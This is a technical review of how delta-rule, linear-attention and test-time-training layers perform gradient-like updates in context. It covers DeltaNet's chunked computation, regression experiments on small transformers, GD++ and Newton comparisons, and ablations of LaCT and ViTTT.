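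Work from 2026 explores methods between a single gradient step and an exact solution. DeltaNet uses the same learning rate for every entry of a key. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry its own multiplier, which the layer adjusts as it processes the text. This is a simple form of preconditioning, which means rescaling a gradient so that directions needing larger steps get them. Rescaling the key used for writing, instead of the gradient, gives the same result, so the change fits easily into existing code.

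In a 340-million-weight model, the multipliers improved in-context recall by 32% over DeltaNet. In a 1.3-billion-weight model, a measure of the inner error remaining after updates on repeated prompts fell from 0.432 to 0.265, but perplexity and long-document scores stayed level with DeltaNet's. The inner loss measures only how well the fast weights return stored values, and much of text prediction evidently depends on other things.

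Zhang and colleagues vary two further settings. One of their layers computes each step from a window of recent key-value pairs instead of just the latest, which puts it closer to the mesa layer. They also pair each value with the key of the preceding token, so that S learns to predict what comes next, whereas DeltaNet pairs the key and value of the same token. The two programs differ only by this shift of one position, but they take gradient steps on different inner losses.

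Researchers disagree about how broadly the term "mesa-optimization" applies to these layers. Irie and Gershman apply it to fast-weight layers in general, since training produces a system with a local loss of its own. Von Oswald and colleagues draw a narrower connection, noting that in MesaNet, training discovers the inner objectives through the keys, values and gates it produces, but people wrote the solver. The same is true of DeltaNet, whose designers built the gradient step into the architecture.

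### Computing the steps in parallel

Each error in the delta rule depends on the fast weights left by the previous token, so computing the updates seems to require a loop. Schlag and colleagues trained DeltaNet with such a loop, which used graphics processors inefficiently and kept the models small. Yang and colleagues found a way to compute many updates at once.

They write the fast weights as a sum, S = Σ uᵢkᵢᵀ, in which uᵢ is the correction made at token i. This is linear attention with corrections in place of values. Starting from zero weights, the correction at token t is

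uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − Σ uᵢ(kᵢ·kₜ))

where the sum runs over the earlier tokens. The formula needs dot products between keys but no fast weights. For the two overlapping keys, whose dot product is 0.6, it gives a pair of equations:

u₁ = 2

0.6u₁ + u₂ = 1

The solution is u₁ = 2 and u₂ = −0.2, and the sum 2·(1, 0) − 0.2·(0.6, 0.8) is (1.88, −0.16), as before. A program that solves both equations together never computes the intermediate weights (2, 0). With more tokens, the coefficients form a triangular matrix, and multiplying its inverse by the values gives every correction.

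Inverting the matrix for a whole text would take too much computation, so Yang and colleagues cut the text into chunks, typically of 64 or 128 tokens. The program solves for all corrections within a chunk, updates S once, and moves to the next chunk. Apart from rounding, the outputs equal those of the token-by-token loop. Some other shortcuts change the result. For example, computing the gradients for both tokens at the starting weights and adding them would give (2.6, 0.8), the same result as linear attention.

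With this method, Yang and colleagues trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and another with 3 billion weights on a trillion. Zhou and colleagues kept the same chunked computation for their multipliers. The mesa layer also runs in chunks, because the part of each conjugate-gradient step that takes the most compute has the form of linear attention and can reuse its code.

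Within a chunk, the code computes dot products, a matrix inverse and matrix multiplications, with no loop over tokens and no line that takes a gradient step. Filan hoped that a programmer could recognize gradient ascent in source code by its repeated improvements, but in this code they are visible only from one chunk to the next. When the model generates text, tokens arrive one at a time, and the same trained weights can run in a plain loop that shows every update. Both programs compute the same function, so a definition of "optimizer" that depends on visible steps would classify one trained model differently depending on which program runs it.

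### Use in released language models

In October 2025, Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Most of its attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which gives every entry of the key its own rate of decay, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. For example, decay rates of 1 and 0.5 would turn fast weights of (2.0, 0.8) into (2.0, 0.4), and the layer would then take an ordinary delta-rule step. If all the rates are equal, the layer is Gated DeltaNet. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi Linear* (2025), reports that the model outperformed full softmax attention under matched conditions on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning.

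In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, one softmax attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the layer counts for three of these models.

| Model | Total weights | Gated DeltaNet layers | Softmax attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 30 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 36 | 12 |
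| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 45 | 15 |

In the largest of these models, 45 layers decay their weights and then take a gradient step on squared error for every token they process. This follows from the architecture and needs no experimental confirmation. It doesn't establish that the model as a whole learns a task from its prompt by gradient descent, because each step fits keys and values that the network itself produced. The output also passes through many other layers, including some with softmax, for which the exact identity fails.

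Designers keep the softmax layers because fast weights are poor at exact recall. Irie, Yau and Gershman (2025), in *Blending Complementary Memory Systems in Hybrid Quadratic-Linear Transformers*, describe the two kinds of memory as complementary because softmax attention retrieves stored values precisely, while fast weights are less precise but need less computation on long texts. When Yang and colleagues put softmax attention in just two layers of their DeltaNet with 1.3 billion weights, its accuracy at extracting facts from web pages rose from 49.5% to 71.0%, above the 66.6% of a transformer that used softmax attention throughout.

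## Experiments on small transformers trained for regression

Unlike a delta-rule layer, an ordinary linear attention layer takes a gradient step only if training gives it suitable weights. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested whether this happens by training small transformers on regression problems. A single linear layer learned to take a gradient step almost exactly. Deeper models were faster than gradient descent, and softmax attention only approximates it.

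### One linear layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained the layer on regression problems, each with its own teacher, a linear model whose ten weights were drawn from a normal distribution. The prompt contained ten inputs, each with ten entries between −1 and 1, along with the teacher's output for each. The layer had to predict the teacher's output for an eleventh input. Training adjusted the layer's matrices to lower the squared error of this prediction. Each batch contained 2,048 new problems, so the layer couldn't succeed by memorizing answers.

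The comparison model was a linear model that started with weights of zero and took one gradient step on the ten pairs, using the learning rate that worked best over 10,000 problems. Ten pairs without noise determine ten weights, so an exact solver would make no errors. One gradient step leaves a loss of about 0.2, and the trained layer's loss settled at the same value.

Two models can have the same average loss and still make different predictions, so equal losses don't prove that they use the same algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged this and ran further tests. On 10,000 new problems, they measured how much the layer's prediction changes with each of the query's ten entries. Because the prediction is linear in the query, these ten sensitivities are the weights of the linear model that the layer has in effect built from the prompt. Their cosine similarity to the weights from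 the gradient step was almost 1, which means the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The layer's predictions were also nearly identical to those from the gradient step.

To compare the matrices, they corrected the trained ones for differences in scale that don't affect the output, then averaged them with the constructed ones. Averaging two networks that work differently usually produces one that works badly, but here the average had the same loss as the originals.

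Two single linear layers that behave the same can hardly be implementing different algorithms. Each layer's prediction is a sum of products of numbers in the prompt, with coefficients that come directly from the layer's matrix products. If the layers agree on every prompt, they must have the same coefficients, and therefore the same matrix products up to scale. As with the constructed layer, this doesn't show which loss the gradient step is taken on.

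When input entries ranged more widely than the −1 to 1 used in training, the trained layer's loss rose sharply, and the loss of gradient descent rose by the same amount. Both failed because a learning rate that suits small inputs is too large for bigger ones. In the one-weight model with x = 2 and y = 6, a rate of 0.25 reached the right weight of 3 in one step. If the input doubles to 4 and the target to 12, the right weight is still 3, but the same rate gives 12. This change of scale would not affect an exact least-squares solver, so the shared failure is better evidence that the layer takes a gradient step than the match on inputs within the training range. The two also matched when applied repeatedly. Both diverged with full-size updates, but with updates cut to 0.75 of their size, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

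### Proofs that one step is optimal

Three papers from 2023 explain why training arrives at this solution. Mahankali and colleagues proved that, for a single layer of linear attention and suitable data, every choice of matrices that minimizes the training loss makes the layer perform one gradient step from zero. Their proof compares the layer with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights and gives the best possible predictions for noisy data of this kind. The training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied linear model and the ridge solution. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it can't invert a matrix as the ridge solution requires, and one gradient step is the closest it can get.

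The result depends on the inputs having the same variance in every direction. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the optimum for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on an unlimited supply of problems reaches the optimum from suitable random starting weights.

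| Paper | Inputs | Teacher's weights | Noise in targets | Result for one linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Normal, equal variance in all directions | Normal, equal variance | Yes | The optimum is one gradient step |
| Ahn and colleagues | Normal, any variances | Normal, equal variance | No | The optimum is one preconditioned step |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | Normal, any variances | Normal, equal variance | No | Gradient flow reaches the preconditioned step |

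Preconditioning helps when the entries of the input have different variances. Suppose the first entry has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, and the teacher's weights are w₁ and w₂. Over many input-target pairs, the average of target times input approaches (4w₁, w₂). A plain gradient step multiplies both numbers by the same learning rate, so it can't recover both weights. A preconditioned step can, by multiplying the first number by 0.25 and the second by 1. The layer can store these multipliers in its key and query matrices, in place of the identity block in the original construction.

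With N pairs in each training prompt, the optimal multiplier for an uncorrelated entry of variance λ is

1 / [(1 + 1/N)λ + T/N]

where T is the total variance of all the entries. For N = 10, the multipliers in the example are about 0.20 and 0.63, smaller than 0.25 and 1. This caution pays off in short prompts, where averages are unreliable, but the multipliers stay fixed after training. Even with an unlimited number of pairs at test time, the layer would recover only 82% of w₁ and 63% of w₂. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett give the general rule: one part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the length of the test prompt, and another part, of order 1/N², never goes away.

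The multipliers depend on the inputs seen in training, not on those in the current prompt. If training prompts are long and the two variances are swapped at test time, the layer estimates the weights as (0.25w₁, 4w₂), however many pairs it reads. The same layer handles noisy targets, unfamiliar teachers, and queries from a different distribution well. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix the problem for a single linear layer, though larger nonlinear transformers handled such changes better. Such a layer works out only part of each solution from the prompt. The rest is fixed during training and is wrong when the input distribution changes.

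The distribution of the targets matters less. Mahankali and colleagues showed that even when a random neural network produces the targets, the optimum is still one gradient step for a linear model, provided the inputs have equal variance in all directions. In a related 2024 paper, *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, the optimal models take their single step from a learned starting point instead of zero.

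All these proofs assume that the pairs in a prompt are independent of one another, which is rarely true of real sequences. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that for linear attention, a prompt whose neighboring inputs resemble each other behaves like a shorter one with independent pairs. Without noise, its effective length is the actual length divided by a measure of correlation that equals 1 for independent inputs. If that measure is 2, a prompt of 40 pairs behaves like one with 20 independent pairs. Errors fall when the query also resembles the inputs before it, and they fall much further for softmax attention than for linear attention, so theories of linear layers don't fully capture how softmax attention benefits from this resemblance.

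### Deeper models and GD++

With two or more layers, the transformers no longer match plain gradient descent and instead outperform it. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model that applies one linear layer twice, and it beat two gradient steps with a tuned learning rate. They proposed a variant of gradient descent, GD++, to fit the model's behavior.

In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also changes the inputs. It replaces every x, including the query, with

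x − γ Σ xᵢ(xᵢ·x)

where γ is a small number and the sum runs over the pairs in the prompt. This is the formula for linear attention again, with inputs as the values, so the same attention head can do both jobs. The effect is to shrink the inputs most in the directions where they are largest.

For example, if the inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1), with squared lengths 4 and 1, the loss is four times as steeply curved in the first direction as in the second. This limits the learning rate, which slows progress in the second direction. At the best rate, each gradient step leaves 60% of the error. With γ = 0.1, GD++ changes the inputs to (1.2, 0) and (0, 0.9), with squared lengths 1.44 and 0.81. At the best rate for these new inputs, the next step leaves 28% of the remaining error.

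GD++ matched the two-layer model almost perfectly, both in the sensitivities and on inputs outside the training range. Matching a model with five different layers required a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all.

One objection is that GD++ was not a standard method and was introduced only after plain gradient descent had failed to fit. Anyone who tries enough variants, with enough adjustable parameters, will eventually find one that resembles the network. It also seems odd that training would produce GD++ in two layers but plain gradient descent in one, if GD++ is better.

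In each layer, the gradient step uses the inputs as that layer receives them, so a layer's change to the inputs affects only later layers. Ahn and colleagues note that the last layer's change has no effect on the training loss. With only one layer, GD++ and gradient descent make the same predictions.

Several findings count against the more serious objection, that GD++ was fitted to the transformer after the fact. Von Oswald and colleagues tuned GD++'s parameters with the same training setup as the transformer, for accuracy on the regression problems rather than resemblance to the network. They also read γ directly from the weights of trained two-layer models. It was 0.179 for prompts of 10 pairs, 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. These are close to the values that best even out the curvature of the loss, which were calculated separately.

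Ahn and colleagues provided independent support by deriving GD++ from the training problem. They proved that, for inputs with equal variance in all directions, GD++ corresponds to a critical point, where the slope of the training loss is essentially zero. When the variances differ, the corresponding algorithm combines GD++ with fixed multipliers for the gradient. The training loss can have several critical points, and a critical point need not be the best solution. But when they trained three-layer models on inputs with five entries of unequal variance, the loss fell almost to zero and the weights approached the predicted ones. The distance from plain gradient descent did not shrink during training.

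GD++ describes very well what these models compute on problems like those in training, but the match deteriorated for inputs far outside the training range. The evidence that GD++ also describes the models' weights is weaker for deep models than for a single layer. In the five-layer model, averaging the trained weights with those of GD++ raised the loss, perhaps because rescaling in one layer can compensate for rescaling in another.

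### Telling algorithms apart by their speed

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, proposed a second-order method, rather than gradient descent, as the algorithm transformers learn. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature and need far fewer steps. Both approach the least-squares solution, so the way to tell them apart is by how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer, not by the final predictions.

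The second-order method they had in mind is iterative Newton. It starts with a rough guess M at the inverse of the overlap matrix S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and improves it repeatedly:

new M = 2M − MSM

Multiplying M by the sum of target-times-input products gives the weights. With a single weight, S is a number, and if S is 4, its inverse is 0.25. The table starts from a guess of 0.1, which gives the same weight as one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1.

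| Further steps | M | Error left by iterative Newton | Error left by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.2176 | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.2458 | 1.7% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.2499 | 0.03% | 7.8% |

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 0.6, while each step of iterative Newton squares it. Gradient descent therefore has to double its total number of steps to match one more Newton step.

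Fu and colleagues trained a transformer much closer to a language model, with 12 layers, softmax attention, and tokens that attend only to earlier ones. Each problem had up to 40 input-output pairs, and each input had 20 entries. They froze the trained model and fitted a new output layer at each depth to get a prediction. For each layer, they then found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps that gave the most similar errors. From about the third layer to the ninth, the matching number of Newton iterations rose by roughly three per layer. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

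A second experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still did as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as with equal variances. The directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, which rules out the preconditioned step that is optimal for a single linear layer, because that step uses the same multipliers for every prompt.

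However, the speed of convergence doesn't identify a unique algorithm. BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature as it goes, matched the layers in the same regular way, so Fu and colleagues conclude only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, although their construction replaces softmax with a simpler function and lets tokens attend to later ones. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that linear attention alone can perform one Newton step for inverting a matrix in two layers.

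Two of the original GD++ authors, Vladymyrov and von Oswald, proved with Sandler and colleagues in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that GD++ is itself a second-order method, with the same kind of convergence as Newton's method. It converges quickly because each layer transforms inputs that earlier layers have already evened out, so the effect compounds. Much of the disagreement between the GD++ and second-order accounts was therefore about whether to call such an algorithm a variant of gradient descent. The linear models and the softmax model of Fu and colleagues may also run different algorithms that happen to converge at similar speeds.

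Vladymyrov and colleagues also proved that every layer of a linear transformer maintains the weights of a linear regression model, whatever values the transformer's matrices have. Since this is true even of an untrained network, evidence that a model has learned to optimize has to come from how the regression weights change from layer to layer, not from their presence.

Work from 2026 has kept the gradient-based description but made it more specific. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* cites a proof that the optimal looped linear transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, takes several preconditioned gradient steps, with preconditioning that adapts to the data, and that training converges to this model quickly. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, also from 2026, suggests why such methods keep appearing. Attention multiplies its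 inputs together, which is what gradient descent needs for linear regression, while an exact formula requires division. Repeated multiplication and addition can approximate the division, as in the table, where M approaches 1/4 without any division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) examines a linear transformer that learns the exact formula instead.

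### Softmax attention and separate tokens

With softmax, a single attention head could not match the loss of one gradient step, but adding a second head closed most of the gap. For a small score s, the exponential is close to 1 + s, so softmax adds an unwanted constant to every weight. Two heads with opposite scores can cancel this constant by subtraction, which leaves a result nearly proportional to the score. For a score of 0.1, e^0.1 − e^−0.1 is 0.2003, and doubling the score gives 0.4027, almost exactly double. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained heads had learned nearly this arrangement. The two-head model followed gradient descent much more closely, but its loss remained somewhat higher than that of the gradient step.

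Layer normalization, another standard component, rescales each token's vector. It also weakened the match, and it raised the loss on ordinary problems, though it helped with inputs much larger than those in training. Practical transformers use these components, so the near-perfect agreement in linear layers can't be assumed to hold for them.

The experiments described so far also put each input and its target into one token. When von Oswald and colleagues gave them separate tokens, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the model's loss dropped, its first layer became sensitive to the next token, which fits the copying step in their construction. They could train this model only with softmax in the first layer, which suggests that softmax helps with copying even though it interferes with the gradient step.

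More recent work has confirmed that the match is approximate. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* also cites a result showing that softmax attention with several heads, trained from random starting weights, approximates a debiased form of gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the approach from predicting numbers to predicting categories. It also cites a 2024 study of adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a prompt designed to cause large errors. These attacks transferred poorly between transformers and classical regression algorithms, and even between transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. If two systems computed the same function, any attack on one would work on the other, so systems that agree closely on randomly generated problems can evidently still differ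 greatly on other inputs.

### How training data determine the mechanism

The match with gradient descent also depends on how many different problems the model is trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear layers on fixed sets of problems instead of an endless supply. The layers did not align with gradient descent when there were very few problems, such as 128, but aligned almost perfectly when there were more than 2,048.

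Linear transformers trained on targets with one level of noise converge to GD++. Vladymyrov and colleagues varied the level from prompt to prompt, which changes the best estimate. With 20 pairs and inputs of variance 1, the ideal estimate is about 100% of the least-squares solution when there is no noise, but only about 80% when the noise has a variance of 5, so a model with one fixed setting can't be right in both cases. The trained models estimated the noise from the size of the targets and scaled their predictions accordingly. The models also carried over part of each update to the next, much like momentum, a standard optimization technique. This learned algorithm outperformed GD++ and several baselines built on ridge regression.

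Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how the variety of the training data determines which mechanism a transformer uses. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences instead of regression problems. Each sequence moved among ten states according to one of a fixed number of tables of transition probabilities, and the transformer had to predict the next state.

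With few tables, the model memorized them. Its early layers identified the table that had produced the sequence, and its later layers retrieved that table's probabilities. With many tables, the model learned to find earlier occurrences of the current state and count which states had followed, a method that also works for tables absent from training. With an intermediate number of tables, the model counted at first, but memorization replaced counting as training continued.

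Gibson and colleagues identified these mechanisms by cutting individual connections inside the network and measuring how much the predictions changed. In both cases the model adapts to its prompt with fixed weights, as the regression models do. But one mechanism looks up a stored answer and the other keeps a tally, and both can be explained without a loss or a gradient step.

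## Interventions on layers that contain an explicit optimizer

Test-time training (TTT) layers have a loss and a gradient step written into their code, unlike the transformers in the regression experiments, where researchers looked for gradient descent that nobody had programmed. But a network might benefit from those steps for some reason other than the fall in the inner loss. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering the steps. Models that climbed the inner loss instead of descending it worked about as well as before.

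### A small network as fast weights

DeltaNet's fast weights are a single matrix. A TTT layer can instead use a small neural network, called the inner model, f. For each token, the slow weights produce a key k, a value v and a query q. The layer first updates f with a gradient step on a loss that compares f(k) with v, then uses the updated f to output f(q). The loss is usually the squared error or the inner-product loss, −v·f(k). If f is a single matrix and the loss is half the squared error, the update is the delta rule.

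An inner model with a hidden layer has the form f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ turns the input into features and W is the last matrix. A gradient step can change both the features φ computes and how W maps them to the output.

As with DeltaNet, ordinary training differentiates through these inner steps. This outer loop lowers the error on the real task. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that the two loops optimize different quantities. After training, only the inner loop runs, and its fast weights return to their learned starting values before each new sequence.

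Researchers commonly describe such a layer as a memory, in which the update stores a pair and the query retrieves it. On this view, fitting the pairs better should improve performance on the task, and designers have added momentum, normalization and deeper inner models to store pairs more accurately.

### Extra steps, reversed steps and missing queries

Liu and colleagues studied two layers, LaCT and ViTTT, in three models. The first was a LaCT language model with 760 million weights, which they tested on books. The second was a LaCT model with 114 million weights, which had to render a scene from new camera positions given two photographs of it. The third was a ViTTT image classifier with 90 million weights.

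Increasing the number of inner gradient steps at inference in trained LaCT models lowered the inner loss but steadily worsened performance on both language modeling and view synthesis.

Next they reversed the sign of the inner gradient and trained the resulting gradient-ascent models from scratch, so the slow weights could adapt to the reversal. In another test, they fed the key into the updated inner model in place of the query. Neither change hurt performance much. For view synthesis, the table reports peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the image is closer to the true one.

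| Model | Language perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 dB | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 dB | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 dB | 79.18% |

These small differences show that the models can work without gradient descent, but not that ascent is better for language or worse for view synthesis, because the table includes no measure of the spread between training runs.

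Liu and colleagues also plotted the queries and keys of a trained view-synthesis model and found that they formed two separate groups, so the inner model was being applied to queries unlike the keys it had been fitted to. They concluded that the findings are "fundamentally incompatible" with memorization. The plain-language summary of *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* on the conference website makes a milder claim, that the memorization view is "incomplete".

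The evidence about queries is the weakest part of the case. Liu and colleagues expected that swapping keys for queries would severely impair ordinary attention, but they did not run that comparison. A linear memory can also retrieve values when its keys and queries form separate groups. Multiplying every key by 10 and dividing every query by 10 moves the two groups far apart but leaves every dot product, and so every retrieved value, unchanged. The same rescaling may not preserve the output of a nonlinear inner model, so the mismatch is stronger evidence in that case.

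### Rewriting the layer as linear attention

The alternative explanation rests on a theorem about inner models whose last stage is a matrix with no added constant, f(x) = Wφ(x). By the chain rule, the gradient for W is always the gradient at the output times the features of the key. A step with learning rate η therefore gives

new W = W + gφ(k)ᵀ

where g is −η times the slope of the loss with respect to f(k). For half the squared error, g is η(v − f(k)), and for the inner-product loss it is ηv. If φ′ stands for the hidden layer after its own update, the output for a query is

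Wφ′(q) + g(φ(k)·φ′(q))

The second term has the form of linear attention, with φ(k) as the key, g as the value and φ′(q) as the query. Over many tokens, the layer adds one such term per update. Liu and colleagues extend the result to momentum, which only rescales the values. They also give separate derivations for ViTTT, whose inner model has a gate and a convolution instead of a final matrix.

A model with two weights shows what the theorem leaves open. Let f(x) = bax, where a is the hidden layer and b is the last layer. Both weights start at 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. The layer reads the same token twice, with key 1 and value 3. At the first reading, the prediction is 1 and the error term g is 0.2. Both weights rise to 1.2, so at the second reading the prediction is 1.44 and g is 0.156. In attention terms, the token contributes a key of 1 and a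 value of 0.2 at the first reading, and a key of 1.2 and a value of 0.156 at the second.

In ordinary linear attention, each key and value depends only on the token's own vector and the slow weights, so identical tokens always get the same key and value. In a layer with an explicit optimizer, keys and values also depend on the inner updates so far, so a program has to carry out those updates to compute them. The theorem, in its general form, changes the description of the layer but not its computation. DeltaNet can also be rewritten as linear attention, with corrections in place of values, although it computes a different function from ordinary linear attention.

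The description is more literal when a layer updates only once, because every key then comes from the same starting weights. Some of the experiments used only one update. *Online Neural Space Time Memory for Dynamic Novel View Synthesis* (2026) notes that Liu and colleagues' view-synthesis test did so on static scenes. *Vision-TTT* (2026) describes ViTTT as taking one gradient step on a whole batch of tokens, which reduces it to a variant of gated linear attention. With one step, no later update can respond to the error left by an earlier one.

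Liu and colleagues' rewriting is also not exact for LaCT as it runs. LaCT orthogonalizes its updates, a technique from the Muon optimizer that makes an update about equally large in every direction. The rewritten formula orthogonalizes each token's contribution separately, but orthogonalizing a sum differs from adding orthogonalized parts. For single numbers, orthogonalization keeps only the sign, so the sum of 3 and −1 becomes 1, while the two numbers separately become 1 and −1, which add up to 0.

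### Six steps to ordinary linear attention

The theorem does not show how much the dependence on earlier updates matters in practice. Liu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the layer one at a time, without restoring any, until only ordinary linear attention remained.

| Variant | Further change | Language perplexity | View synthesis | Image accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 16.43 | 25.94 dB | 79.34% |
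| 1 | Update only the last matrix | 15.93 | 25.97 dB | 79.63% |
| 2 | Remove weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 dB | 79.63% |
| 3 | Replace the inner network with one matrix | 16.23 | 25.71 dB | 79.39% |
| 4 | Remove learned step sizes for each token | 16.12 | 25.70 dB | 79.39% |
| 5 | Remove momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 dB | 79.39% |
| 6 | Remove orthogonalization | 16.80 | 25.73 dB | 79.54% |

Where a model lacked a component, its score simply carries over. ViTTT has no orthogonalization, so its last step removed gradient normalization instead.

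Linear attention ends with a perplexity of 16.80, which is 0.37 above the original LaCT (the full TTT model) and 0.87 above Variant 1, the best in the table. The paper's introduction gives 0.87 as the gap between linear attention and the full model, but the correct figure is 0.37. Linear attention is 0.21 dB below the original LaCT in view synthesis and 0.20 percentage points above it in image classification.

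Variant 1 scored best on all three tasks, so gradient steps on the hidden layers hurt performance overall in these models. Variant 1 also weakens one explanation from Liu and colleagues, who suggest that keys can replace queries because the hidden layer changes between processing the key and the query, which keeps the two distinct. In Variant 1 the hidden layer never changes, and they report replacing queries with keys only for the original layers.

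Two removals raised the language model's perplexity, by 0.38 for weight normalization and by 0.83 for orthogonalization. The largest change in the table therefore came from removing a component designed to improve optimization. Variant 6 also still takes gradient steps, since it is plain linear attention, which takes one on the inner-product loss at every token. The ablation shows that these models need little of the elaborate machinery around the gradient step, but it can't show that they work without the step itself.

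The simplifications also make the layer faster. If only the last matrix changes and nothing normalizes it, the fast weights are a running sum, so a program can sum separate stretches of the text in parallel and combine the totals. Normalization prevents this because each update then depends on the normalized result of the one before. For Variant 5, the parallel program raised the layer's inference throughput from 14.4 million to 57.3 million tokens per second, a factor of 4.0. Variant 6 sped up by a factor of only 1.4 because its token-by-token version was already fast. In a whole model, the parallel form of Variant 2 made training 1.19 times as fast as with the original LaCT.

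### When ascent only relabels the values

LaCT and ViTTT both use the inner-product loss −v·f(k), which makes the ascent experiment much less surprising. Ascending this loss is the same as descending it with the sign of every value reversed. To store 5 under a key, a descending layer needs the value 5 and an ascending layer needs −5. Training produces the values, so it can supply whichever sign is useful. The inner loss rises only if one measures it against the values before reversing their signs.

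Liu and colleagues recognize this and explain the result by saying that the model absorbs the sign. If so, the result isn't evidence against memorization, because the ascending layer can store the same pairs. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) proves a related equivalence that doesn't require changing the values. An ascending layer gives the same outputs as a descending one if its last matrix starts with the opposite sign and the network also reverses the sign when it reads the output. Two training runs may not reach matching solutions, but the equivalence makes similar scores unsurprising. Hu also found that the ascent option in the ViTTT code reverses only the gated part's updates, while the convolution still descends.

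Squared error has no such symmetry. For a matrix of fast weights, ascent gives

new S = S + β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I + βkkᵀ) − βvkᵀ

Relabeling the values can fix the sign of the last term but not the first, where ascent turns the delta rule's minus sign into a plus. Ascent therefore strengthens old content that the delta rule would weaken. With β = 0.5, ten tokens that share a unit-length key would shrink the old content to about a thousandth of its size under descent and multiply it by about 58 under ascent.

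Hu trained a small classifier with plain squared error, with the layer's update performing either descent or ascent. In each problem, the classifier read 12 labeled examples from eight classes and then classified a new one. Over three runs, accuracy averaged 79.47% with descent and 70.38% with ascent. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the classifier learned to use even the ascent update. The short sequences helped by limiting how much the stored content could grow. With Hu's step size of 0.35 and keys of length one, 12 updates can enlarge it at most 37-fold, whereas a long text would allow far more growth.

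For larger models, Hu used two released language models with TTT-Linear layers and changed the updates only at inference. Each layer's inner model is linear and has a squared-error loss. The table gives the language models' perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

| Change at inference | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Current prediction removed from the gradient | 13.15 | 11.68 |
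| No inner updates | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient ascent | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

The ascent figures don't contradict Liu and colleagues, because these models had no chance to adapt to ascent. A model trained with values of one sign would also fail if someone reversed the sign after training. The other rows are more informative. Removing the inner updates raises perplexity more than fourfold, so the models depend heavily on them. Removing the current prediction, which turns a plain write into an error correction, raises perplexity by only about 3%.

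The code partly explains this small effect. TTT-Linear normalizes the prediction before comparing it with the target. The prediction's squared length is then constant, so the squared error reduces, up to a constant, to an inner-product loss on the normalized prediction. Hu proves that the prediction's direct contribution to the gradient vanishes at the layer's initial settings, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then scales the prediction's entries differently, which brings the contribution back. In three trained models, it averaged 25% to 32% of the size of the full gradient. Even without this contribution, the update depends on the fast weights through the normalization, so the layer doesn't become plain linear attention.

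Released squared-error layers thus fall between the two cases. At their initial settings, ascent would again amount to reversing the targets, and a retrained model might perform better than the formula for plain squared error suggests. Hu's small classifier lacks this normalization, so it doesn't establish what would happen in a large model that has it.

Liu and colleagues exclude another family of layers, whose inner updates directly optimize the final task loss. In a language model with such layers, the inner loss can be the error in predicting the next token of the text being read. The target is then the actual next token, and the network can't reverse its sign as it can with values it produces itself.

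### Why a lower inner loss can hurt

The damage from extra inner steps also has an explanation that doesn't involve memory. The keys, values and step sizes were trained for a fixed number of updates and may not suit any other number. For example, a learning rate that suits one step may be too large for five. Liu and colleagues explain the damage by this mismatch, so the experiment can't distinguish their account from one in which the layer does store pairs.

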